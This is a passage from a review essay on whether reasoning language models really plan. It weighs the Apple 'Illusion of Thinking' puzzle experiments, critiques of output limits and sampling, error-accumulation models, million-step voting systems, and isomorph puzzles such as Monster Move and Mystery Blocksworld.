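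The number of thinking tokens rose with the size of the puzzle and then fell near the point of collapse, although most runs were far below the token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic limit on how far reasoning effort can grow. But a model trained to keep its answers short would also produce fewer tokens on long puzzles, and token counts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

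The collapse is weak evidence about the model's method, since it would happen whether the model was recalling memorised answers or making slips while following an algorithm. The position of the first mistake is more informative.

### Where the first mistake falls

The first mistakes came early. For eight disks, which take 255 moves, the revised paper puts the typical first error at about move 40 in one passage and about move 50 in another. For ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it was around move 100. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

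This is odd, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete solution for ten, on the same pegs. So if Claude was following the shortest solution, it made mistakes with twelve disks in a sequence of moves it had got right with ten.

Neither a player reciting a stored list nor one following the recursive method with a constant error rate should have this problem. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have interfered with the opening moves. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently across sizes. That is a fair description, but with about 25 runs per size, some of the difference could be chance.

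On average across all puzzle sizes, the reasoning models got further than the standard ones before their first mistake, but their results varied more. At sizes where both kinds always failed, the standard models sometimes got further.

### Were the answers too long?

The best-known objection, from Lawsen (2025), is that the models ran out of space. The first section cited this paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, as the *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*. According to its contribution statement, Alex Lawsen provided the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the key mistake in River Crossing. The acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, with most of the writing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author but removed its name to comply with the preprint server's rules.

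In a later version, Lawsen withdrew the comment's main calculation. He had assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again at every step, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. A model would then run out of its 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models' accuracy collapsed. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list. Lawsen says that a draft written by Claude assumed that tokens grow in proportion to the number of moves, and that the other assumption came from a human who commented on the draft.

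At the corrected rate of about ten tokens per move, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000. The models therefore had room for twelve disks but not thirteen. The Apple team dropped all sizes above twelve from the revised paper, so Lawsen's objection was right about those sizes. His objection does not explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,500 tokens.

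Lawsen's revised argument is that the models stop early to avoid writing too much, even when they have room. As evidence, he cites a Twitter user who repeated the test and got the reply "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This shows that models sometimes abbreviate, but Lawsen doesn't say how often. Stopping early also doesn't make the moves already listed wrong, and the Apple team reports wrong moves after a few hundred tokens. Abbreviation may explain some of the failures with ten or twelve disks, but it is a poor explanation of the errors with eight.

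A team at the Spanish National Research Council tested the role of answer length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a position and asked only for the next few moves. Each new request started from the position Gemini had reached. They ran this ten times for each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, although none of its answers had to be long.

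The shorter requests also changed the task. A request that begins midway through the solution starts with disks scattered over the pegs, while the textbook recipe starts with a single tower. Olive's iterative method depends on whether the smallest disk has just moved, which you can't tell from the position alone. Goal recursion works from any position, so a player who used it well would find the short requests easier than one long list. The result is therefore evidence against the output limit as the main cause, and it suggests that Gemini was not reliably using goal recursion.

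### Did random choices cause the errors?

The software that runs a language model usually chooses each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Even if the correct token is very likely, the software will occasionally pick another, and a long list gives it many chances to do so. Some critics blamed the collapse on these unlucky picks.

The Apple team tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. The model still collapsed, and slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. The difference was much larger in Blocksworld. With random choices, the model solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and didn't collapse until 30 blocks, but at temperature zero it collapsed at four.

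Random picks are therefore not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and these errors accumulate over a long list at any temperature, as the section on carrying out a known method explains. The experiment does not show whether the models had a sound method but executed it unreliably.

### River Crossing

Some of the original River Crossing tests had no solution. A boat for three people can carry at most five pairs of actors and agents across safely, but the team tested six or more pairs with a boat that size and marked every answer wrong. They left these cases out of the revised paper, explaining that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They do not plainly say that the earlier cases were impossible. Lawsen overstates his case when he writes that the models lost marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, because he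 gives no example of a model that recognised one.

The correction matters less because most of the models had already failed at three pairs. That puzzle takes 11 crossings with a two-person boat, and the first error came as early as the fourth crossing. Output limits and accumulated slips don't convincingly explain failure on an answer that short.

The revised paper includes a chain of thought in which Claude fails with only two pairs. Claude could restate the rule about actors and agents but could not apply it reliably. It first rejects several legal crossings as violations. It then accepts a plan that does break the rule, because one actor ends up on the far bank with the second actor's agent while the first actor's agent is on the near bank.

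Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models do worse at River Crossing than at Tower of Hanoi because large versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. They argue that difficulty can't explain the gap, since the search for an 11-move solution is far smaller than the search for a 255-move one. The number of possible positions supports this argument. Three actors, three agents and a boat can each be on either bank, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 positions, while eight disks on three pegs have 3⁸ = 6,561.

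But the number of positions measures difficulty only for someone who has to search. In the Tower of Hanoi, the two heuristics from the previous section settle every move after the first. In River Crossing, the player has to choose the passengers for every trip and check the boat and both banks against the rule. Rarity and difficulty would each make the models do worse at River Crossing, so the results don't show which is responsible.

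The Spanish team repeated the experiment with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, a size that makes the puzzle solvable for at most three pairs. So another reasoning model from the same year seems to have been able to solve the puzzle that most of the Apple team's models failed. Gemini also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst, and used the most tokens, when the boat held three people and there were four or five pairs.

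The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because the solution repeats one simple pattern. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the safety rule never matters. The solution takes 197 crossings, which shows that a reasoning model can produce a list of nearly 200 correct steps, more than the solution for seven disks requires. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few valid plans, and the player has to find one. In these tests, length was less of an obstacle than choosing correctly among many possible moves.

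Lawsen raises a similar point about Blocksworld. He quotes a prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instruction may have wasted effort on it. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves, but the appendix does not discuss this objection.

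### Giving the models the algorithm

In another experiment, the Apple team added the recursive Hanoi algorithm to the prompt, written as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. They expected this to help, since following a method should take much less computation than finding one. But the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

Critics replied that the models already knew this algorithm, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. Claude's chains of thought support the critics, because Claude stated the whole recursive method while working on two disks, without having been given it. On this view, the experiment shows that the models failed to execute the method but doesn't test whether they could find one.

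Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment on Checker Jumping, where the models are less likely to have memorised an algorithm, and again found no meaningful improvement. But while the Hanoi pseudocode fixes every move in advance, the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search, in which the player tries each legal move in turn and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it must still do all the trial and error. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether models can carry out a fixed sequence of steps, and the result does not resolve the critics' objection.

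The Hanoi experiment also used the recursive method, which strains memory more than Olive's rule does. If a model failed with Olive's rule too, even while writing out the position after each move, it would be harder to attribute the failure to its memory for goals.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen asked several models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. He gives no exact figures and says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable estimate. He concludes that the models can reason about the puzzle and had failed only because they had to write out every move.

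The Apple team's reply is about tools, which are programs a model can run while it works on a problem. They compare a model using tools to a student who asks to use software in a calculus exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands integration. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese gives good replies in Chinese by following a rulebook. In their view, a model can likewise use a tool well without understanding the problem. They also ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code.

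Only part of this reply addresses Lawsen's argument. His models wrote a program but did not run it, and he judged whether it was correct. The Chinese room is also an awkward example for the Apple team, because a person with the right rulebook could list all the Hanoi moves without understanding the puzzle. By that standard, a perfect list of moves wouldn't show understanding any more than a program does. The last argument is weak too, because many programmers write correct code that they could never execute by hand without a mistake.

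The team's better argument is that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. The program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is the same for three disks as for 15, so a model that has memorised it will pass Lawsen's test with any number of disks.

Writing the program is good evidence that a model has a correct description of the method, but it does not show that the model worked the method out or uses it when listing moves. In the experiment with the supplied algorithm, models were given a correct description and still made mistakes. Lawsen's test and the Apple team's test are compatible, and together they suggest that the models could state the method but could not reliably follow it for 255 moves.

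A stronger test would require a program that the tutorials don't contain, such as one that finds the shortest route between two arbitrary positions. The textbook method doesn't always find that route, so a model that wrote a correct program would have had to adapt the method or draw on a rarer source.

### Playing against a simulator

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended thinking, to a simulated Tower of Hanoi so that the models didn't have to keep track of the disks themselves. Each model chose one move at a time, and the simulator blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The model could also see all its earlier moves.

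This should have made the puzzle easier, because illegal moves no longer ended the attempt and the model could undo a bad legal move. Yet both models collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, about 40% of the time they continued from such a position exactly as they had before.

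Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of two imaginary players, one who always makes the best move and one who picks among the legal moves at random. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two players choose moves with the same probabilities and 1 if their choices never overlap. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices grew less like those of either player, and the models repeated preferred moves that did not lead to the goal. Su and colleagues conclude that the models follow their most probable sequence of moves, and succeed when that sequence happens to be the solution.

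This experiment is better evidence of the models' method than the collapse is. A player who uses goal recursion can easily recover from one bad move, but a player who relies on a remembered sequence, or on the alternating pattern of moves, doesn't know how to continue from a position that the sequence never reaches. The models behaved much more like the second player. Their success with small towers is therefore weak evidence that they had a general method, even if they could have written the program.

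The evidence is limited, however, because Su and colleagues ran each test only once and did not connect any reasoning models to the simulator. They suggest that reasoning models may behave the same way, but tested them only on complete lists. On those lists, the reasoning models did better than the standard ones but still collapsed by eight disks. No answer reached the 30,000-token limit, which is further evidence that length was not the cause.

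The Spanish team saw similar loops when they had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns. Each copy received the other's latest moves, worked out the position and proposed the next few moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks, well before a single copy did. In most failed runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They also kept using many tokens on puzzles they could not solve, so the drop in effort that the Apple team observed does not happen in every failure.

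### Broader tests and newer models

Later researchers designed tests to address some of the objections. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for each evaluation and leaves out any whose shortest solution would not fit in a model's output. It allows about 12 tokens per Hanoi move and stops at eight disks for a model that can write 32,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for thinking. It also varies the starting position and the names of the pegs. Varying the starting position is more useful, since a template can still work when the pegs are renamed.

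Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% on the ten hardest, but these include Sudoku and logic grids as well as the Tower of Hanoi, so the average is little guide to performance on any one puzzle. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. This supports the Apple team's decision to test models without tools, because scores obtained with tools can hide large differences in what models do unaided.

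*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results on nine puzzles for six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. The paper groups its results by level instead of by number of disks, so it is hard to tell how far the models had advanced beyond the eight disks of 2025.

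GPT-5 Pro's failure at the fourth level is surprising because it had the best overall results. About 80% of its answers were correct across all the puzzles, and it did well on River Crossing and Checker Jumping, where most of the other models broke down. The scoring may explain this. Utsho and colleagues record a "fail" when a model gives a complete answer that breaks the rules, and a "collapse" when it gives no complete or readable answer within its budget. They class GPT-5 Pro's result as a collapse. A model that described the method instead of writing out hundreds of moves would get the same label, so Lawsen's objection about abbreviated answers applies here too.

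Utsho and colleagues argue that as puzzles grow, a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on heuristics should collapse abruptly. This is a poor test for the Tower of Hanoi, because both explanations predict an abrupt collapse. Each new disk doubles the number of moves, so their own formula for accumulating errors predicts a sharp collapse even for a player who uses the right method but occasionally slips.

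Results for River Crossing have improved more clearly. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained mostly reliable as the puzzles grew, while the reasoning models in the Apple study had mostly failed at three pairs. This counts against the idea that reasoning models as a class can't follow a safety rule while planning. It does not show whether the newer models search better or have seen more examples. The results also don't test Sébastien Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5 and its successors, because the study's newest OpenAI model is GPT-5 Pro.

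## Carrying out a known method over thousands of moves

The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed at about eight disks could mean that the models had no general method, or that they had one but executed it unreliably. Knowing how much failure occasional slips alone would cause helps distinguish these explanations.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier moves. It gets two moves right with probability *p* × *p*, and *N* moves with probability *p*^*N*. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so

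success rate = *p*^(2^*n* − 1).

| Disks | Moves | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | under 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. Squaring hardly changes a rate close to 100%, but it turns 36% into 13% and then into less than 2%. A model with the right method and a small, constant error rate would therefore look competent up to some size, then fail almost every time with a few more disks. The table also shows that making a tenth as many mistakes lets a player complete a list of moves ten times as long, which adds only about three disks.

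### Is the error rate constant?

The Apple results allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. If its success rate there was 95%, then *p*^31 = 0.95, which makes *p* about 0.9983, or one mistake in roughly 600 moves. At the same error rate, it should solve eight disks 0.95^(255/31) = 66% of the time, but it almost never solved them.

The small number of trials doesn't explain the gap. With 25 attempts, a true success rate of 85% at five disks could look like 95%, but at the same error rate per move, even 85% implies a 26% success rate at eight disks. The first mistake also came too early, typically around move 40 or 50. At one mistake per 600 moves, most eight-disk attempts would contain no mistakes.

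DeepSeek-R1's results are easier to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. With such a rate, its 18.2% success at eight disks implies about 3% at nine, which is close to the collapse that the Apple team reported.

So Claude made more mistakes per move with eight disks than with five. This rules out one simple explanation of the collapse, but it doesn't show that Claude lacked a method. The error rate would rise if Claude fell back on a bad heuristic for large towers, or if it applied the right method throughout but lost track of the disks more often as its text grew longer.

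Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of the second kind. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. They suggest that it also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small deviations add up over a long text until a wrong token beats the right one. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, *q*. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

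accuracy = 1 − *e*^(−1/(*rc*²)).

Accuracy on this curve stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If we choose *r* so that accuracy is 95% at 31 moves, the curve gives 4% at 255 moves, compared with 66% for a constant error rate. Setting *q* to 1 gives 19% instead, and setting it to 3 gives 1%. A model with a sound method could therefore collapse about where Claude did. This is only an illustration, because the formula has not been fitted to Claude's results and accounts for the number of disks only through the number of moves.

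Raju and Netrapalli ran their own Hanoi test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution, and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list would not fit. The prompt included the rule for using the binary digits of the move number to find which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, roughly following their curve, and they attribute this to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

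The fit alone only modestly supports that conclusion, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline. An experiment on multiplication is more persuasive. When the prompt made Gemini Flash tag each digit with its place value, it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini Pro with an ordinary prompt. We would expect this if the errors came from attending to the wrong digits.

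Raju and Netrapalli's curve failed completely in only one case, Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Accuracy did follow the curve once the prompt prescribed an algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini Pro had been switching between methods for different lengths. If so, at least some errors on long tasks come from using an inconsistent method, as Shojaee and colleagues suggested for the Tower of Hanoi.

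### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

A mistake may also change what a model does next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*^*N* as only a baseline, because models can recover from mistakes and because one mistake can make others more likely. But much of the evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes is observational, and a hard task produces errors early and late even if the early ones don't affect the late ones.

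Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem by deliberately inserting the mistakes. They designed a task that requires no planning and no recall from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. On each turn, the researchers name a word and the model adds its number to a running total. If the total is 30 and the next word has the number −12, the correct reply is 18.

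Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Mistakes carried forward from earlier turns can't alone explain this fall, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

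To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at the start even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone lowered their accuracy. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Very large models without thinking were almost perfect after a correct record but also got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of errors may contain more errors.

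Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn afresh because the thinking from earlier turns was no longer in the text. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without thinking, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

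Thinking also let models take many more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the large non-thinking models they tested got beyond six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. They acknowledge that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel, so the task is less sequential than the Tower of Hanoi, where each move depends on the position left by the last.

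These results show that a model can fail at a long task even when it has nothing to work out. Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that the Apple models knew the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. That doesn't follow, since a model reciting a memorised opening would also make many correct moves before going wrong.

Self-conditioning is also a doubtful explanation of the Apple collapse. An answer failed at its first illegal move, so any later errors which that move caused could not affect the score. Earlier mistakes in the chain of thought could still have led to the first illegal move in the final list, but Sinha and colleagues tested the effect between turns, not within a single long reply.

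### A million moves without a mistake

If long texts cause the errors, a model should do better when it never has to produce one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into 1,048,575 separate tasks of one move each. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended thinking, and completed every task without an error.

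Each prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the current position, the previous move and Olive's iterative method for choosing the next move, with the direction set for an even number of disks. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call. No prompt included reasoning from earlier calls.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on randomly chosen steps and found that it hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Claude's error rate, by contrast, rose between five and eight disks. Their result suggests that a larger tower does not in itself make a move harder if the model is given the rule and the current position. Reasoning models were not clearly better than small models at these single steps.

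Without correction, a system that makes one mistake per thousand moves has a 0.999^1,048,575 chance of completing 1,048,575 moves without an error, or about 1 in 10^455. The system therefore put each move to a vote, asking the model the same question repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

The arithmetic is simple if each vote is independent and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by three. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, which makes the probability of choosing the right move

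1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

With *p* = 0.999, a three-vote lead makes the odds in favour of the right move 999³ to 1, or nearly a billion to one. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is then about 99.9%, compared with about 35% for a two-vote lead. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would need few extra votes per move.

In practice, the votes were not fully independent. On step 10,241, the system needed 18 votes because the model kept reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and so repeatedly proposed the same wrong move.

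To reduce such repeated errors, the software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. The software also rejected any new position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This check catches lost or duplicated disks but not illegal moves.

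### Where one step at a time fails

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared three ways of having models solve the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping: writing the whole solution in one reply, continuing from the latest position over a series of replies, and making one move per call. All three prompts included an optimal strategy, and the model had to write out the position after every move. One move per call generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it continued over a series of replies.

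The Apple team's experiment supplied the recursive method, which left open whether models failed because they lost track of nested goals. The Hanoi comparison helps to answer this question. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt gave an iterative strategy, which has no nested goals to remember, and the written positions meant that the model did not have to reconstruct the board. Single replies were still less reliable than separate calls, so memory for goals cannot fully explain failures on long lists.

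In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no single step wrong more than 8% of the time, which is why voting works so well on this puzzle. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini rarely made mistakes on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

Voting makes errors more likely on steps where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it less than 2% of the time. Later calls can't repair the mistake because each call receives only the current position. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a general model of long tasks, in which survival depends mainly on how often a system detects and repairs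 its errors.

LEAD, the method the paper is named after, restores a little context. If several samples disagree about the next move, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it. The software drops any prediction that contradicts the move already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This helps because a step may be hard only at the start of a reply. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. With 12 of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with ordinary voting to 56% with LEAD.

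At the hard steps in Checker Jumping, o4-mini usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong board, for instance by leaving one red checker out of a long row. Different models failed at different steps, which suggests that the difficulty came from the models rather than the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé think that numbering the checkers would help, as the numbers on Hanoi disks seem to, but they did not test this. In the Tower of Hanoi, most of o4-mini's errors were instead wrong choices of move, even though it had the rule.

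### Who solved the puzzle?

The million-move result can be interpreted in two opposite ways: either the models already knew how to solve the puzzle and only needed safeguards against their own errors, or the researchers solved the puzzle and left the model to carry out the routine steps.

Meyerson and colleagues provide some support for the first reading. They report that when they supplied no strategy, the models most often suggested this one. So an extra call at the start could probably have produced the rule the researchers put in the prompt. But the rule is well documented, so a model that suggested it may have retrieved it.

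However, besides supplying the rule, the researchers split the task into single moves, chose what each call would see, set the number of steps and designed the voting. In each call, the model only had to check whether disk 1 had just moved, compare two disks if necessary, and copy out the new position. Someone who had never heard of the Tower of Hanoi could do this from the instructions, and so could a program a few lines long.

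Comparing the result with earlier tests shows how much depended on the combination.

| | Whole list in one reply | One or a few moves per request |
|---|---|---|
| No method supplied | Shojaee and colleagues: near zero at about eight disks | *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*: consistent failure from about eight disks; Su and colleagues: loops, and collapse with fewer disks than in a single reply |
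| Method supplied | Shojaee and colleagues: collapse at about the same size; Raju and Netrapalli: collapse on long lists | Meyerson and colleagues: 20 disks without an error |

In these tests, neither supplying a method nor asking for fewer moves at a time was enough alone. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed and only Meyerson and colleagues used voting. Su and colleagues' models also saw all their earlier moves, which may have led them to repeat themselves. A better test would keep the voting and the separate calls but remove the rule from the prompt. If the model still solved the 20-disk puzzle, it would have had to supply the method itself.

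The million-move result is strong evidence that a model that fails on a long list may still be able to follow the rule. It does not refute Kambhampati's view that models have probably not learned the algorithm, because the algorithm was in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only "execution", which carries out a plan, and not "insight", which produces one.

The researchers also tried a version in which the model does some of the planning. Some calls to GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. The model found how to split the problems without a worked-out rule from the researchers, but it may have retrieved the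 decomposition too, since schools teach long multiplication as a series of smaller multiplications.

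## The same puzzle in unfamiliar words

GPT-4.1-mini completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi when its prompt included the rule for choosing each move. Without that rule, a model may have to recognise the puzzle before it can recall a method, and words like "disk" and "peg" make the puzzle easy to recognise. Isomorphs, which are puzzles with the same structure but different names for the parts, test how much a model depends on such words. A solver that uses only the structure should do equally well on the original puzzle and its isomorph.

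Planning researchers usually describe a puzzle by listing, for each action, the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action changes. In Blocksworld, this is how a player picks up a block *x* from the table:

> pick-up(x) requires clear(x), ontable(x) and handempty,
> and replaces them with holding(x).

Here is the same action with made-up strings for names:

> kvq(x) requires zto(x), mwe(x) and rpi,
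> and replaces them with ujd(x).

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. It treats names as arbitrary labels, so it gets the same results with either version. Someone who reads the plain version already knows that you can't pick up a block with another on top of it, but with the obfuscated version they have to work this out from the rules and remember it.

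If a model relies on the wording to find a stored answer, it should fail when the names change. But a model that works from the rules might also do worse, because familiar names make rules easier to apply. Experiments on people show how much familiar names can help.

### Monsters and globes

In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised the three-disk Tower of Hanoi as stories about three monsters holding globes of different sizes. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two versions. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to each other. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. In both, every monster must end up with a globe that matches its own size.

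| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three pegs | Three monsters | Three globe sizes |
| Three disks, smallest to largest | Three globes, largest to smallest | Three monsters, largest to smallest |
| Only the smallest disk on a peg can move | If a monster holds two globes, it can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster can change its globe |
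| A disk can't go on top of a smaller one | A globe can't go to a monster that holds a larger one | A globe can't become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

All three puzzles have the same 27 positions and the same legal moves between them, but people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on Monster Move. In a 1985 paper, *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions and found that some took people up to 16 times as long as others. The hardest took about 29 minutes, while the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs took less than two.

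The amount of searching can't explain these differences, because the positions and moves are the same. Some participants may have seen the Tower of Hanoi before, but both monster stories were presumably new to them, so memory probably doesn't explain the gap between the two stories.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the gap to working memory. In Monster Move, people compared two globes quickly when the same monster held both, but took longer when different monsters held them, since they had to keep one size in mind while looking at the other. Monster Change is harder still, because the player must imagine the globe at its new size before making any comparison.

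These delays on single moves were too short to directly explain the differences in total time, but they prevented people from planning. At first, participants moved slowly, made illegal moves and got no closer to the goal. After enough practice with the rules, they could plan two moves at a time and finished in about a minute, whichever version they had. Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model of this process has a working memory of about five items. At the start, the two main rules of Monster Change take up four and five items, compared with three and four in Monster Move, so remembering a rule leaves little or no room for thinking ahead. With practice, each rule shrinks to a single item.

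A display that reduces the load on memory should therefore help. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate the puzzle directly solved Monster Change in half the time that others needed with paper and pencil. Changing a puzzle's story doesn't always make it harder. When psychologists turned the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle into elves and men, which were just as easy to picture, solution times did not measurably change.

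Random strings are more like Monster Change than like elves and men, because they take away the everyday knowledge that makes the rules easy to remember. A language model may therefore do worse on an obfuscated puzzle even if it was working from the rules all along, so a fall in accuracy after renaming does not by itself show retrieval.

### Transfer without recognition

In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) tested whether practice on one version of the Tower of Hanoi helps with another. They gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions: the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, Monster Move and a puzzle about stripping paint. The order of the versions varied from person to person.

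People got faster from one version to the next, whichever they started with. The exception was the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, which they solved no faster after earlier practice, probably because they were already about as fast as they could be. Earlier experiments had found less transfer. Gunzelmann and Blessing attribute the improvement to extra practice and a standard way of presenting the puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the presentation.

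Only two of the 37 participants could accurately describe how the puzzles were alike. Gunzelmann and Blessing conclude that participants mostly transferred general know-how about carrying out strategies. So people can use what they learned on one puzzle to solve another without being able to explain the connection. The same may be true of a language model, which makes it hard to show that a model has not recognised a disguised puzzle.

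### Mystery Blocksworld

Starting in 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on Blocksworld and other planning problems in a benchmark they called PlanBench. In Mystery Blocksworld, they kept the structure of Blocksworld but replaced the names of the actions and facts with words that gave no clue to their meaning. Ordinary language models solved some of the plain problems but almost none of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that the models relied on approximate retrieval and could not keep track of how actions change the world. In 2024 they tested o1, which solved more of the disguised problems than the earlier models but still did worse on them than on the plain ones.

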